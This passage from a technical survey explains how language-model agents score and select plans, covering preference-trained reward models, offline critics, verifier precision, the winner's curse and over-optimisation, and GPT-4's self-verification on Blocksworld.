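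Another trap lies in adding values up over the steps of a plan. An agent that stands at the sink for five steps with a value of 0.9 collects a total of 4.5 without finishing anything. The advantage avoids this by subtracting the value of the current position:

$$A^{\pi}(h,a)=Q^{\pi}(h,a)-V^{\pi}(h)$$

Here *Q* is the value of taking action *a* after history *h* and then following the policy. An action that leaves the expected outcome unchanged has an advantage of 0. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that using the advantage under any policy as the reward for each step doesn't change which policy is best, but that using *Q* can lead to a worse policy.

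### Preferences between trajectories

A third source of labels is a judgement that one trajectory is better than another. The Bradley-Terry model turns two scores into the probability that the first trajectory wins, and training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the recorded preference:

$$L=-\log\sigma\left(R(x,h^{+})-R(x,h^{-})\right),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

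*R* is the score, *x* the task, *h*⁺ the preferred trajectory and *h*⁻ the other. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal. If the preferred trajectory scores 2 points higher, its predicted probability of being preferred is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13.

The loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 5 to every score for a task leaves it unchanged. The scores can rank candidates for one task, but they are not probabilities, and they don't show when every candidate is bad. An estimator that receives a model's past results can reduce its cross-entropy using only the model's overall strength, while ignoring the new question. Because the loss depends only on differences, Zhang and colleagues cancel the effect of that strength by comparing two questions for the same model, and they add a weighted cross-entropy term to keep the outputs usable as probabilities.

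What a score measures depends on why the judges preferred one step to another. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that if judges compare single steps by the value of where they lead, the reward fitted to those comparisons reproduces differences in value. Such scores are suitable for choosing the next step, but a system that adds them up as rewards treats steps that are useful only for where they lead as goals in themselves.

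Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ARMAP*, generate the preferences automatically, with Llama-3.1-70B in several roles:

1. The language model reads an observation from the environment and proposes a task.
2. An agent running on the language model attempts the task and records its actions and observations.
3. The language model reads the record and rewrites the task to match what the agent did, which can turn a failed attempt at one task into a success at another.
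4. The language model alters some of the actions to produce a similar run that fails the rewritten task.
5. A reward model learns from the resulting triplets of task, successful run and failed run.

The reward model is a vision-language model with three billion parameters and an added layer that outputs a score. Chen and colleagues used 2.5 million tokens to generate 4,064 pairs for ScienceWorld and 6.6 million tokens to generate 2,436 pairs for WebShop.

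The observations come from the environment, but the success labels come from the language model, so its mistakes enter the training data. In one printed ScienceWorld example, the task is to focus on a jug in the greenhouse and then move it to a green box in the kitchen, but the run labelled successful stops after the agent focuses on the jug. A scorer trained this way can learn how the environment responds, but the training cannot correct the language model's errors about what earns reward.

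Once trained, the reward model picks one of up to ten complete attempts the agent makes at a task. It therefore scores finished runs, and each task can require up to ten runs in the environment. The table gives average scores out of 100 on ScienceWorld's familiar tasks for a strong agent and a weak one.

| How the run is chosen | Llama-3.1-70B agent | Phi-3.5 agent (3.8B) |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling, no scorer | 53.9 | 10.0 |
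| Most probable actions, no scorer | 57.2 | 9.5 |
| Best of ten, trained on pairs | 57.3 | 20.0 |
| Best of ten, trained on pairs, 1/25 of the data | 50.6 | 13.9 |
| Best of ten, trained on success and failure labels | 47.2 | 17.7 |
| Best of ten, Llama-3.1-70B prompted as scorer | not reported | 16.0 |

The scorer doubles the weak agent's result but barely changes the strong agent's. Chen and colleagues conclude that performance doesn't fall dramatically when the scorer is trained on little data. For the strong agent, however, the scorer trained on 1/25 of the data and the one trained on success and failure labels both do worse than random sampling without a scorer.

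The artificial failures may explain this. In the printed ScienceWorld example, the failed run tries to connect a painting to the kitchen and the agent to a bathtub. A scorer can learn to reject nonsensical actions like these without learning to recognise a competent attempt that goes wrong, which is how a strong agent mostly fails. The printed WebShop failure is subtler, with the agent buying a 20-watt speaker when the request was for 6 watts. In WebShop, picking the best of ten raised the strong agent's score from 50.4 to 62.0. The two examples fit this explanation but are too few to establish it.

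The trained scorer beats the prompted one only modestly, by 4 points when picking from ten runs and by 1.8 points (28.3 to 26.5) when each scorer guides a tree search. It is also less than one-twentieth the size. But it chose a toothpaste with fluoride for a request that excluded fluoride, and it could not compare the lifespans of dragonflies and chipmunks. Chen and colleagues suggest that a prompted language model could correct its scores in such cases.

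In ALFWorld, GPT-4o succeeded on 82% of one set of tasks and 90% of the other when it took the most probable actions. Using the scorer to choose from five attempts raised these rates to 84% and 95%.

### Values from logged attempts

A step's return counts only what happened later in the same run. Suppose an agent finds a dirty plate in one logged run but puts it away unwashed, and in another run starts with the dirty plate in hand, washes it and succeeds. Return regression uses a target of 0 for finding the plate, because the first run failed. Offline reinforcement learning can combine the two runs because it builds each target from the estimated value of the next state.

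Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, fit two functions to a fixed set of records:

$$L_Q=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(r+\gamma V(s')-Q(s,a)\right)^2\right]$$

$$L_V=\mathbb{E}\left[w\left(Q(s,a)-V(s)\right)^2\right]$$

Here *s* is the current state and *s′* is the next one. The weight *w* is τ when *Q* exceeds *V* and 1 − τ otherwise. At τ = 0.5, *V* is the average value of the actions in the records, so it reflects the behavior of the agent that collected them. As τ approaches 1, *V* approaches the value of the best action in the records.

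In the example, half the recorded actions after picking up the plate lead to success and half to failure. *V* is 0.5 at τ = 0.5 and 0.8 at τ = 0.8. With τ = 0.8 and no discount, finding the plate has a value of 0.8 even in the run that failed, instead of 0.

Using two functions also keeps the estimator from overvaluing plans that sometimes succeed by luck. The guessing plan succeeds in a fifth of kitchens. If the uneven weights applied directly to its outcomes, its value at τ = 0.8 would be 0.5. Kostrikov and colleagues apply the weights only across actions, while *Q* averages evenly over what the environment does, so the guessing plan's value stays at 0.2. In practice, this averaging depends on the network giving similar values to similar histories, since long histories rarely repeat exactly.

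No setting of τ gives the estimator information about an action that nobody tried. Kostrikov and colleagues avoid using values of unseen actions during training because such values are often too high. The same error can occur when a language model proposes a new action and the agent uses the estimator to score it.

*Retrospex* (Xiang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) trains an offline critic for a language-model agent on past attempts. At each step, it combines the critic's action values with the likelihood that the language model gives each action, much as SayCan does. It gives the critic more weight in tasks that need more interaction with the environment. Because the critic stores the experience in its parameters, past attempts don't have to be added to the prompt at run time. Xiang and colleagues report that it outperformed strong baselines in ScienceWorld, ALFWorld and WebShop.

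*Planning without Search* (Hong, Dragan and Levine, 2025) applies implicit Q-learning to an agent's thoughts, the short statements of intent it writes before acting. A language model summarises the history, and GPT-3 turns the summary and the thought into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning. A network with only two hidden layers then estimates *Q*(*s*, thought, *g*), the likelihood of reaching a future situation *g* from the current state *s* given that thought. During training, *g* is a random later state from the same run, and the reward is 1 for reaching it, so even a failed run contains many examples of situations that the agent did reach.

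When the agent has to decide, it proposes a thought. A language model then writes two good and two bad outcomes that might follow, and the network estimates the likelihood of each. The agent reads the results as a verbal critique and may revise its thought once. In one example, the agent plans to tell a sceptical donor about a charity's achievements. The network gives a likelihood of 0.11 that the donor becomes interested and 0.58 that the donor remains unconvinced, so the agent decides to offer financial reports instead.

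These likelihoods differ from plain frequencies because Hong and colleagues set τ to 0.8 for every outcome, which makes *V* give more weight to the thoughts most likely to bring that outcome about. For "the donor remains unconvinced", those are the agent's worst thoughts, so the estimated risk rises.

The method was tested on WebShop, on persuading a simulated donor to donate up to $2, and on Avalon, a game in which the agent must help its team without revealing its own role. The training runs came from weak agents, which in Avalon, for example, won 21.4% of 2,500 games. GPT-4 made the final decisions.

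| Method | WebShop success | Avalon wins | Average donation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct: thoughts but no critic | 27% | 21% | $0.54 |
| Critic gives one success score | 27% | 25% | $0.53 |
| Agent picks from five thoughts, no revision | 30% | 28% | $0.61 |
| Full method | 48% | 47% | $0.87 |
| Best result from search with 30 simulations | 48% | 42% | $0.78 |

Each figure comes from 100 test runs, so the improvement over ReAct in WebShop is about three standard errors, while the five-point lead over search in Avalon is less than one. The advantage over search is clearer in speed. A decision took 5 seconds in WebShop and 6 in Avalon, compared with 46 and 62 for the strongest search methods. But the WebShop search agent used a different language model, so the critic may not account for the whole difference there.

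The second row of the table bears most directly on scoring. Giving the agent a trained estimate of success as a single number barely helped. An agent can't tell from a score of 0.3 what to change. But the agent used the number to revise a thought, and in the third row it chose among the five candidates itself. Neither test used the trained estimates to choose the highest-rated candidate, so the experiment doesn't show how well the estimator would rank plans.

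### Learning from the plans it selects

In online training, the agent carries out the plan with the highest score, and the result becomes the scorer's next training label. CoPiC's critic is trained this way.

The main reason to keep training a value estimator is that using it to choose actions changes the policy. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta et al., 2026) restates the classic result that if *Q* is exact for some policy, an agent that always takes the action with the highest *Q* does at least as well as that policy. But that agent follows a new policy, which the old values no longer describe. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) accordingly distinguishes two kinds of scorer used in reinforcement learning, reward models, which stay fixed so that the goal doesn't change, and critics, which keep learning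 so that they follow the current policy.

*Hista and Numca* (2026) gives the usual update for a critic trained alongside a language model. With no discount, it is

$$L=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(V(s_t)-G_t\right)^2\right],\qquad G_t=V_{\text{old}}(s_t)+\sum_{i\ge 0}\lambda^i\delta_{t+i}$$

$$\delta_t=r_t+V_{\text{old}}(s_{t+1})-V_{\text{old}}(s_t)$$

Each δ measures how much better or worse a step turned out than the critic had predicted. Suppose the critic values holding a dirty plate at 0.5 and holding a clean one at 0.8, and the agent washes the plate and then finishes the task in one more step. The two δs are 0.3 and 0.2. With λ = 0, the new target for holding the dirty plate is 0.8, the critic's estimate for holding the clean one. With λ = 1, the target is 1, the actual result.

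Online training needs a steady supply of new runs. *ProAct* (2026) notes that critics for small game-playing networks could learn from enormous numbers of runs, but language-model agents produce far fewer. As a result, their critics' estimates are noisy and training is often unstable. *ProAct* instead estimates values from sampled continuations.

More runs don't help if they all use the same plan. Suppose a scorer starts by rating the guessing plan 0.9 and the searching plan 0.1. The agent keeps guessing, and the guessing plan's score falls towards its true value of 0.2. That is still higher than 0.1, so the agent never tries searching, even though it always works. Trying low-rated plans now and then would correct the error, though some of those runs would fail.

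## How accurate must scores be before choosing by them helps?

If a scorer's errors are random, it only has to be more accurate than chance for choosing the highest-scoring plan to do better on average than choosing at random. But agents seldom choose at random. Without a scorer, an agent would carry out the plan to which its language model assigns the highest probability, or try several plans and keep the one that worked. A weak scorer can do worse than either method.

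### Measures of accuracy

Pairwise accuracy is how often a scorer gives the better of two plans the higher score. Guessing gives 50%, and ties count as half correct. Top-choice accuracy, which some papers call Hit@1, is how often the plan with the highest score is a good one. It depends on the candidate plans as well as the scorer, because even a perfect scorer fails when every candidate is bad.

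Some scorers only accept or reject plans. Their precision is the share of accepted plans that are good, and their recall is the share of good plans they accept.

Calibration is separate from ranking. A scorer that gives every plan the average success rate is perfectly calibrated but can't rank plans. If it instead gave good plans 0.02 and bad plans 0.01, it would rank them perfectly but be badly calibrated. Calibration matters when the agent uses the score itself, for instance to decide whether any of its plans is worth carrying out.

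Success after selection, the rate at which the chosen plans work, is the measure closest to what a user wants. It should be compared with the success rate of a random choice and that of a perfect selector, which picks a working plan whenever the list contains one. If these are 50% and 94%, a scorer that reaches 68% has achieved about two fifths of the possible gain over random choice.

A researcher who has scored and carried out *M* plans for a task can work out success after selection for every shorter list without running anything more. *V-STaR* (2024), which trains scorers for solutions to reasoning problems, gives the formula:

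$$\text{success with } k \text{ candidates}=\frac{1}{\binom{M}{k}}\sum_{i=1}^{M-k+1}\binom{M-i}{k-1}\,y_i$$

Here *y*ᵢ is 1 if the plan with the *i*th highest score works and 0 if it fails, and the binomial coefficient in the sum counts the lists of *k* plans in which that plan ranks first. Suppose that, of five plans, only the second- and third-ranked work. The chance of success is 40% with one candidate, 50% with two, 40% with three, 20% with four and 0% with all five. The scorer ranks most pairs sensibly, but it gives the highest score to a plan that fails, and the full list always includes that plan.

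Pairwise accuracy can overstate how well a scorer chooses between plans if the pairs mix different tasks, because the scorer gets credit for recognising that one task is easier than another. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analysed a language model's ratings of software patches. The model ranked a working patch above a broken one 79% of the time across tasks. When both patches were for the same task, which is the only comparison relevant to choosing a plan, it did so 75% of the time.

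A plan can also win most comparisons with another plan and still earn less on average. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one candidate that always earns 0.6 and another that earns 0.61 with probability 0.51 and otherwise nothing. The second wins 51% of comparisons, so a scorer trained to predict winners would choose it, even though its average reward is only 0.31.

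### Which errors change the choice

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whether or Where?* that rescaling the scores doesn't change which plan is chosen, as long as the plans stay in the same order. A constant bias, such as rating every plan 0.1 too low, therefore does harm only if the agent compares scores with a fixed threshold, for example by rejecting any plan rated below 0.5.

A bias towards one type of plan, however, can make choosing by score worse than choosing at random. Suppose a scorer rates plans as if plates were always on the countertop and marks plans down for extra steps, so that it gives the guessing plan 0.95 and the searching plan 0.9. Choosing between the two at random would succeed 60% of the time. Choosing the higher score always selects the guessing plan, which succeeds 20% of the time. Lowering both scores by the same amount would not change the choice.

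### Plans that either work or fail

Suppose an agent has four candidate plans, each with a 50% chance of being good. The scorer accepts 90% of good plans and 40% of bad ones, and the agent carries out one of the accepted plans at random. Out of 100 plans, the scorer accepts 45 of the 50 good ones and 20 of the 50 bad ones, so its precision is 45/65, or 69%. It rejects all four candidates 1.5% of the time. The agent therefore succeeds about 68% of the time, compared with 94% for a perfect selector.

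Iyengar proves the general formula:

$$S_N=\frac{tp}{q}\left(1-(1-q)^N\right),\qquad q=tp+f(1-p)$$

*N* is the number of candidates, *p* is the share of plans that are good, *t* and *f* are the shares of good and bad plans that the scorer accepts, and *q* is the share of all plans it accepts. The chance of success is the precision, *tp*/*q*, multiplied by the chance that the scorer accepts at least one plan. Adding candidates raises only the second factor, which cannot exceed 1, so the chance of success never exceeds the precision.

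| Candidates | Half the plans good: this scorer | Half good: perfect selector | A tenth good: this scorer | A tenth good: perfect selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 50% | 9% | 10% |
| 2 | 61% | 75% | 14% | 19% |
| 4 | 68% | 94% | 18% | 34% |
| 20 | 69% | over 99% | 20% | 88% |

The same scorer is used throughout the table, with a pairwise accuracy of 75%. When only a tenth of the plans are good, its precision drops to 20%, because it accepts four bad plans for every good one. Pairwise accuracy alone therefore doesn't determine how often the chosen plan will work. For hard tasks, rejecting bad plans also matters far more than accepting good ones. Raising *t* from 90% to 100% would increase precision only to 22%, while cutting *f* from 40% to 10% would increase it to 50%.

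With a single candidate, filtering can only do harm, because the agent has no alternative if it rejects that candidate. Iyengar tested an agent that made one attempt at each of 492 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, and found that discarding patches rated below 0.5 cut its success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%. A method that set the threshold from a small labelled sample used no filter for one attempt, a lenient one for two and a stricter one for four or more.

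The formula describes tasks of equal difficulty, but real tasks vary. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) tests this by taking 32 sampled answers to each of 512 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and flipping a known share of an otherwise perfect scorer's verdicts.

| Share of verdicts flipped | Success after choosing from 32 answers |
|---|---|
| None | 77% |
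| 10% | 53% |
| 30% | 29% |
| 50% | 21%, about the same as not selecting |

If every question had the same 21% chance of a correct answer, the formula would give over 99%, 71% and 38% for the first three rows. The measured figures are lower, most likely because correct answers cluster on the easier questions. On a question where only 2% of the answers are correct, a scorer that errs 10% of the time accepts about five wrong answers for every correct one. A scorer that checked only whether the answer had the right format reached 21%, so it was no more useful than a coin flip.

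Language models used as judges can be more lenient than the scorer in the worked example. Iyengar tested eight of them on MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems. A judge picked at random accepted 93% of the correct answers and 51% of the wrong ones. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so majority voting did little to filter them out. Going from one judgement to a majority of nine raised the acceptance of correct answers to 95.5% and of wrong answers to 53.4%, and success after selection barely changed. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the judges' errors overlapped less. Nine judgements cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised success by 4.8 points when choosing from 64 answers. Voting raises precision only if it raises the ratio of *t* to *f*.

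A bad plan can be worse than no plan. Suppose a good plan gains 1 and a bad one loses *c*. At 69% precision, acting on an accepted plan produces a gain on average as long as *c* is below 2.25. At 20%, *c* must be below 0.25. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured this trade-off on short programming tasks. The agent kept writing programs until one passed a basic set of tests, and a more thorough set then checked whether that program was correct. When wrong programs were penalized, the best limit on attempts was often below ten, and sometimes zero, even though there was no penalty for making more attempts. Tasks that need many attempts tend to be hard, and on hard tasks a larger share of the programs that pass are wrong. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) proves a version of this, showing that the more failures come before the first accepted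 answer, the more likely that answer is to be wrong.

Precision also changes with the model that writes the plans. Stroebl and colleagues found that, among programs that passed the basic tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. Iyengar found that the tests catch a stronger model's mistakes less often. Of the wrong programs, 1.5% of Vicuna-7B's passed, compared with 31% of GPT-4o's. Both results can hold because a weak model writes so many more wrong programs. An accuracy figure measured with one planner therefore cannot be assumed to hold for another.

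### Plans of varying quality

Many environments give partial credit, as WebShop does, so plans are better or worse and not simply good or bad. The standard model for this case takes both the true values and the scorer's errors to be normally distributed. Lee and colleagues derive the expected gain from choosing the highest of *N* scores:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{value of chosen plan}]-\mu=\rho\,\sigma\,e_N$$

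Here μ is the average value of the plans, σ is the standard deviation of their values, ρ is the correlation between score and value, and *e*ₙ is the expected maximum of *N* independent draws from a standard normal distribution. *e*ₙ is 0.56 for two draws, 1.16 for five and 1.87 for twenty. The formula follows because the highest of *N* scores is on average *e*ₙ standard deviations above the mean score, and a plan whose score is *z* standard deviations above the mean has an expected value only ρ*z* standard deviations above the mean value, because part of the high score is luck.

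If plans are worth 50 points on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and a scorer's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the plans' true values, then choosing the top-scored of five plans gives an expected value of 55.8, compared with 61.6 for a perfect selector. With twenty plans, the figures are 59.3 and 68.7. In this model, any scorer with a positive correlation ρ helps, and its expected gain over choosing at random is ρ times that of a perfect selector.

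Correlation and pairwise accuracy are linked:

$$\text{pairwise accuracy}=\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}$$

A correlation of 0.5 therefore corresponds to a pairwise accuracy of 67%. Lee and colleagues use the two formulas to ask whether having more candidates can make up for a poor scorer. A scorer with 79.4% pairwise accuracy has a correlation of 0.80, and one with 61.5% has a correlation of 0.35. The worse scorer needs 907 candidates to match what the better one achieves with 8, because the expected maximum grows slowly with the number of candidates. They warn that 907 is only a rough figure, since real values are bounded and may not be normally distributed.

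The chosen plan's score is also too high. If each score is the true value plus an independent error, the expected overstatement is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{score}-\text{value}]=\sigma\,e_N\,\frac{1-\rho^2}{\rho}$$

In the example, the highest-scoring of five plans has an average score of 73.3 but an average value of 55.8, an overstatement of about 17 points. With twenty plans, the overstatement is 28 points. Choosing the highest score favours plans whose scores are too high by chance, and a longer list is more likely to include a large error. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which studies it in randomised experiments, observes that someone who only wants the best option cares about its true outcome, not the accuracy of its estimate. The overstatement matters when an agent relies on the score after choosing, for example to judge whether the plan is worth carrying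 out.

If the correlation ρ is known, the scores can be corrected by multiplying each one's distance from the average by ρ². This turns 73.3 into 55.8 and leaves the ranking unchanged. An estimator trained to minimise squared error learns to shrink its predictions in this way, at least for plans like those in its training data.

### The 90% threshold

The models so far concern a choice from a finished list. An agent that uses scores to steer a search relies on them repeatedly, and Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, tried to find out how accurate they then have to be. The plans were short programs: database queries for questions from two datasets, Spider (400 questions) and Bird (300 harder ones), and Python programs for 500 GSM8K problems. CodeLlama-13B wrote all of them. The study compared three ways of using a score:

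- Re-ranking samples five complete programs and keeps the one with the highest score.
- Iterative correction has the model revise its best program for up to ten rounds, using the score to decide what to keep and when to stop.
- Tree search builds a program one piece at a time. It completes each unfinished program in several ways, scores the results, and extends the one with the highest score.

Chen and colleagues varied the accuracy of a simulated scorer. For each program, it returned the correct score *s*, based on the known answer, with probability τ, and 1 − *s* otherwise. If *s* is always 0 or 1 and a coin flip settles ties, the scorer's pairwise accuracy is exactly τ.

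Re-ranking improved steadily as τ rose. On the database questions, none of the three methods beat CodeLlama-13B's most probable program, chosen without a scorer, until τ reached about 0.8. Iterative correction was usually no better than re-ranking until the scorer was perfect. Tree search did worse than the other methods up to 0.8, then improved sharply at 0.9 and began to overtake them. One likely reason it needs such an accurate scorer is that it rates each step by the highest score among several completions, so a single mistakenly high score can misdirect the whole search. Tree search was also at least 10 to 20 times slower.

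The 90% figure is a rough guide at best, because it comes from one generator and from random errors, whereas real scorers repeat their mistakes. Chen and colleagues then measured the pairwise accuracy of actual language models, some prompted and some fine-tuned on correct and incorrect programs.

| Scorer | Spider | Bird | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B, prompted | 58.2% | 49.4% | 62.2% |
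| CodeLlama-13B, fine-tuned | 69.7% | 62.1% | not tested |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, prompted | 67.0% | 64.3% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, prompted | 76.5% | 76.2% | 93.8% |
| CodeLlama-13B, prompted, with execution feedback | 83.6% | 79.6% | 70.6% |
| CodeLlama-13B, fine-tuned, with execution feedback | 88.5% | 85.1% | not tested |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, prompted, with execution feedback | 90.0% | 89.2% | 76.5% |

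Fine-tuning added 11.5 points on Spider and 12.7 on Bird. Execution feedback added more, up to 30.2 points on the database questions and 8.4 on GSM8K. It gave programs that failed to run a score of zero and added the output of the rest to the scorer's input. The zero scores accounted for most of the gain on the database questions. In half of 50 misjudged pairs from Bird, CodeLlama-13B had given the higher score to a query that could not run. But getting this feedback requires carrying out the plan. That is harmless for a query whose result is discarded, but not for most plans for a robot or a shopper.

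The scorers' effect on actual success followed from these figures. On Spider, the most probable query was correct 62.3% of the time. Sampling five queries and re-ranking them with scorers that had no feedback did worse, at between 57.5% and 61.5%. Queries sampled with some randomness tend to be worse than the most probable one, so re-ranking helps only if the scorer chooses well enough to more than offset that loss. With a fine-tuned scorer that had feedback, re-ranking reached 70.3%, close to the 71.0% reached with a perfect scorer. Tree search reached 67.5% with the same fine-tuned scorer and 76.2% with a perfect one.

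No real scorer made either of the elaborate methods significantly better than re-ranking. Chen and colleagues looked at 37 Spider questions that re-ranking got right and iterative correction got wrong. In 29, the scorer preferred a wrong query, and in 15 of those the agent had written a correct query and then replaced it.

### Measurements since 2024

These models are now several generations old, and their percentages are a poor guide to how current ones perform. *When Reasoning Beats Scale* (Anjum, 2025) repeated the Spider test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before answering. Its pairwise accuracy was 51.3%, compared with 58.4% for CodeLlama-13B. But when each scorer chose among newly written queries, the small model's choices were correct 56.0% of the time and CodeLlama-13B's 54.0%. The difference is eight questions out of 400, too few to establish that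 the small model chooses better. However, CodeLlama-13B's seven-point lead in pairwise accuracy gave it no visible advantage in choosing queries.

The task can matter more than the age of the model. GPT-4-Turbo reached 93.8% on school mathematics in 2024, while Lee and colleagues quote 58.8% for the much newer GPT-5.1 at predicting which of two machine-learning programs will perform better when run. When they put a selector with 56% pairwise accuracy inside three agents that write such programs, all three got worse results. The selector was better than chance, but in two of the agents it replaced actually running the programs, and in the third it replaced a slower language-model judge.

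The best type of scorer also varies by task. On MATH-500, Iyengar found that picking the answer with the highest combined rating from many scorers gave 86% to 93% success, depending on the number of candidates, compared with about 81% when language-model judges picked. On GPQA, the same combined rating reached about 43%, while a single call to a judge reached 46% to 49%. A developer can learn in advance which scorer works better on a task only by labelling some outcomes from that task.

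### When more candidates make the choice worse

In both worked models, a longer list either helps or makes no difference, but in other cases it can hurt. Suppose 45% of an agent's drafts are searching plans, 45% are unwashed plans and 10% are guessing plans. The scorer marks down plans that leave the plates unwashed, but it scores every plan as if the plates were always on the countertop. It therefore ranks guessing plans first, searching plans second and unwashed plans last. It orders two plans of different types correctly 85% of the time.

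| Candidates | Success after selection |
|---|---|
| 1 | 47% |
| 3 | 69% |
| 5 | 65% |
| 20 | 30% |

With a few candidates, the scorer helps mostly by removing the unwashed plans. As the list grows, it becomes almost certain to contain a guessing plan, which the scorer always ranks first. The selected plans' scores then rise while their actual quality falls, which is called over-optimisation.

*Reasoning critics enable better parallel search for software engineering agents*, from the cloud company Nebius, describes critics trained to predict the outcome of a coding agent's run. Letting the critic choose from more trajectories could lower the quality of the result. The critic also misled the agent when it was choosing between possible next steps during a run. The agent took the step with the highest predicted value, and these values rose over the course of runs that went on to fail. An accurate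 critic's values would fall towards zero as a failing run neared its end. Nebius attributes both effects to the search, which keeps looking until it finds cases that the critic overrates.

Gui and colleagues show when such a decline is possible. Let *Q*(*u*) be the average true value of candidates whose score lies at quantile *u*, so that *u* = 0.99 marks the start of the top 1% of scores. The expected value of the chosen candidate is then

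$$V_N=\int_0^1 Q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du$$

The factor *Nu*ᴺ⁻¹ concentrates near *u* = 1 as *N* grows. With 64 candidates, about half of all choices come from the top 1% of scores. Adding candidates can therefore make results worse only if *Q* falls somewhere, meaning that candidates with higher scores are worse there. A defect confined to the top 1% barely affects pairwise accuracy or a choice from five plans, but it can largely determine a choice from several hundred.

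Whether *Q* starts to fall depends on how the scorer's errors are distributed. A very high score could come from an excellent plan or from a very large error. With normal errors, large ones are so rare that an excellent plan remains the more likely cause, and *Q* keeps rising. With Laplace errors, which are large somewhat more often, *Q* levels off. With heavy-tailed errors, huge mistakes are common enough that an extreme score carries almost no information, and the chosen plan is no better than average. If the errors are largest on bad plans, even normal errors can make the choice worse than random. Pairwise accuracy was 82.8% in one of the simulations where selection eventually failed.

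Gui and colleagues found such failures uncommon outside simulations. They tested 13 trained reward models on five sets of tasks, with 32 answers to each question. In six of the 65 combinations, the top-scoring eighth of the answers was worse than average, and all six involved the same set of short Python tasks. One reward model did best when choosing from two programs and lost 5.9 points by 32. Three others made results worse even when choosing from two, and lost 7.6 to 17.1 points by 32. One of these three had 340 billion parameters, so large size did not prevent the problem. Ordinary pairwise accuracy identified the risky combinations about as well as a measure of only the top scores. However, these tests used single answers, and an agent's plan has many more steps at which a scorer can go wrong.

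Over-optimisation doesn't always occur with coding agents either. In Iyengar's analysis of SWE-bench Verified, with 2 to 16 attempts per issue, choosing the highest-scoring patch worked better than any fixed threshold.

The remedy that takes the least compute is to choose from fewer candidates. Gui and colleagues used half of the questions to set a limit on the number of candidates and tested it on the other half. The limit recovered 9.2 points on the six problem combinations and less than one point on average over all 65. The critic can also be retrained on the runs it scored too highly, but Nebius considers this slow and expensive because each round needs a new search and new outcomes.

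Nebius trained critics that write out their reasoning, and penalised them for approving failed runs. The strictest version lost a full point for each false approval and gained only half a point for each correct one. These penalties made the critics more cautious. But when critics chose from ten runs on each of 50 software issues, a strict critic did about as well as a lenient one that had only been prompted. On some issues, the strict critic scored every run zero, including a working one that the lenient critic recognised. On others, the lenient critic gave high scores to several failed runs, while the strict critic picked the run that had solved the problem.

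## Can a language model tell its own good plans from its bad ones?

A scorer that misjudges a plan may lack facts about the environment, or it may have the facts and reason badly from them. Planning problems with formal rules separate these two causes. Researchers usually write them in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which lists the starting facts, the goal, and the preconditions and effects of every action. The most common example is Blocksworld, where a single hand must rearrange stacks of blocks and can lift a block only if the hand is empty and nothing is on top of the block. The full problem description fits into a prompt, so missing facts cannot explain why a model misjudges a plan.

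From a starting state *s*₀, a plan of *T* actions produces the states

$$s_t=\gamma(s_{t-1},a_t),\qquad t=1,\dots,T$$

where γ applies the effects of action *a*ₜ. The plan is valid if each action's preconditions hold in the state before it and the last state meets the goal. A program called VAL settles this by stepping through the plan.

Checking a plan looks much easier than producing one. With four possible actions at each step, there are about a million sequences of ten actions, but checking any one of them takes only ten steps. However, if a model tracks each step correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets through all ten without a mistake only 60% of the time. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) argues that this difference in difficulty applies to algorithms, and that checking need not be any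 easier for a language model that mostly retrieves text resembling what it has seen.

### Tests with GPT-4

Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, had GPT-4 write and check its own plans for 100 Blocksworld problems. GPT-4 judged each plan in a separate call and, if it rejected the plan, tried again with its own criticism in the prompt, up to a limit of 15 attempts. GPT-4 solved 55 problems this way, compared with 40 in a single attempt and 88 when the plan validator VAL checked the plans. It approved 54 of the 55 valid final plans, but also 38 of the 45 invalid ones, a false-positive rate of 84%.

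That rate overstates how often GPT-4 approved bad plans. The loop discards a plan as soon as GPT-4 rejects it, so the invalid plans left at the end are mostly ones it failed to catch. The precision is more informative. Of the 92 plans that GPT-4 approved, 59% were valid.

Stechly and colleagues extended the test to three more kinds of problem. Self-critique lowered GPT-4's success from 5% to 3% in the Game of 24 and from 16% to 2% in graph colouring, where connected points need different colours. In Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps the rules of Blocksworld but gives the actions and properties misleading names, success fell from 4% to zero. GPT-4's main fault was now rejecting correct answers rather than accepting wrong ones. It rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings and 100 of 103 valid Mystery Blocksworld plans, so the loop discarded good answers and ended on worse ones. Simply sampling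 up to 25 answers until a correct checker accepted one raised success to 42% in the Game of 24 and 44% in graph colouring.

They also had GPT-4 judge Blocksworld plans from several sources.

| Plans that GPT-4 judged | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| Invalid: random actions | 100 of 100 |
| Invalid: every step possible, but the goal is missed | 98 of 100 |
| Invalid: contains an impossible step | 70 of 100 |
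| Invalid: GPT-4's own, with an impossible step | 25 of 40 |
| Invalid: GPT-4's own, goal missed | 3 of 5 |
| Valid | 78 of 100 |
| Valid: GPT-4's own | 53 of 55 |

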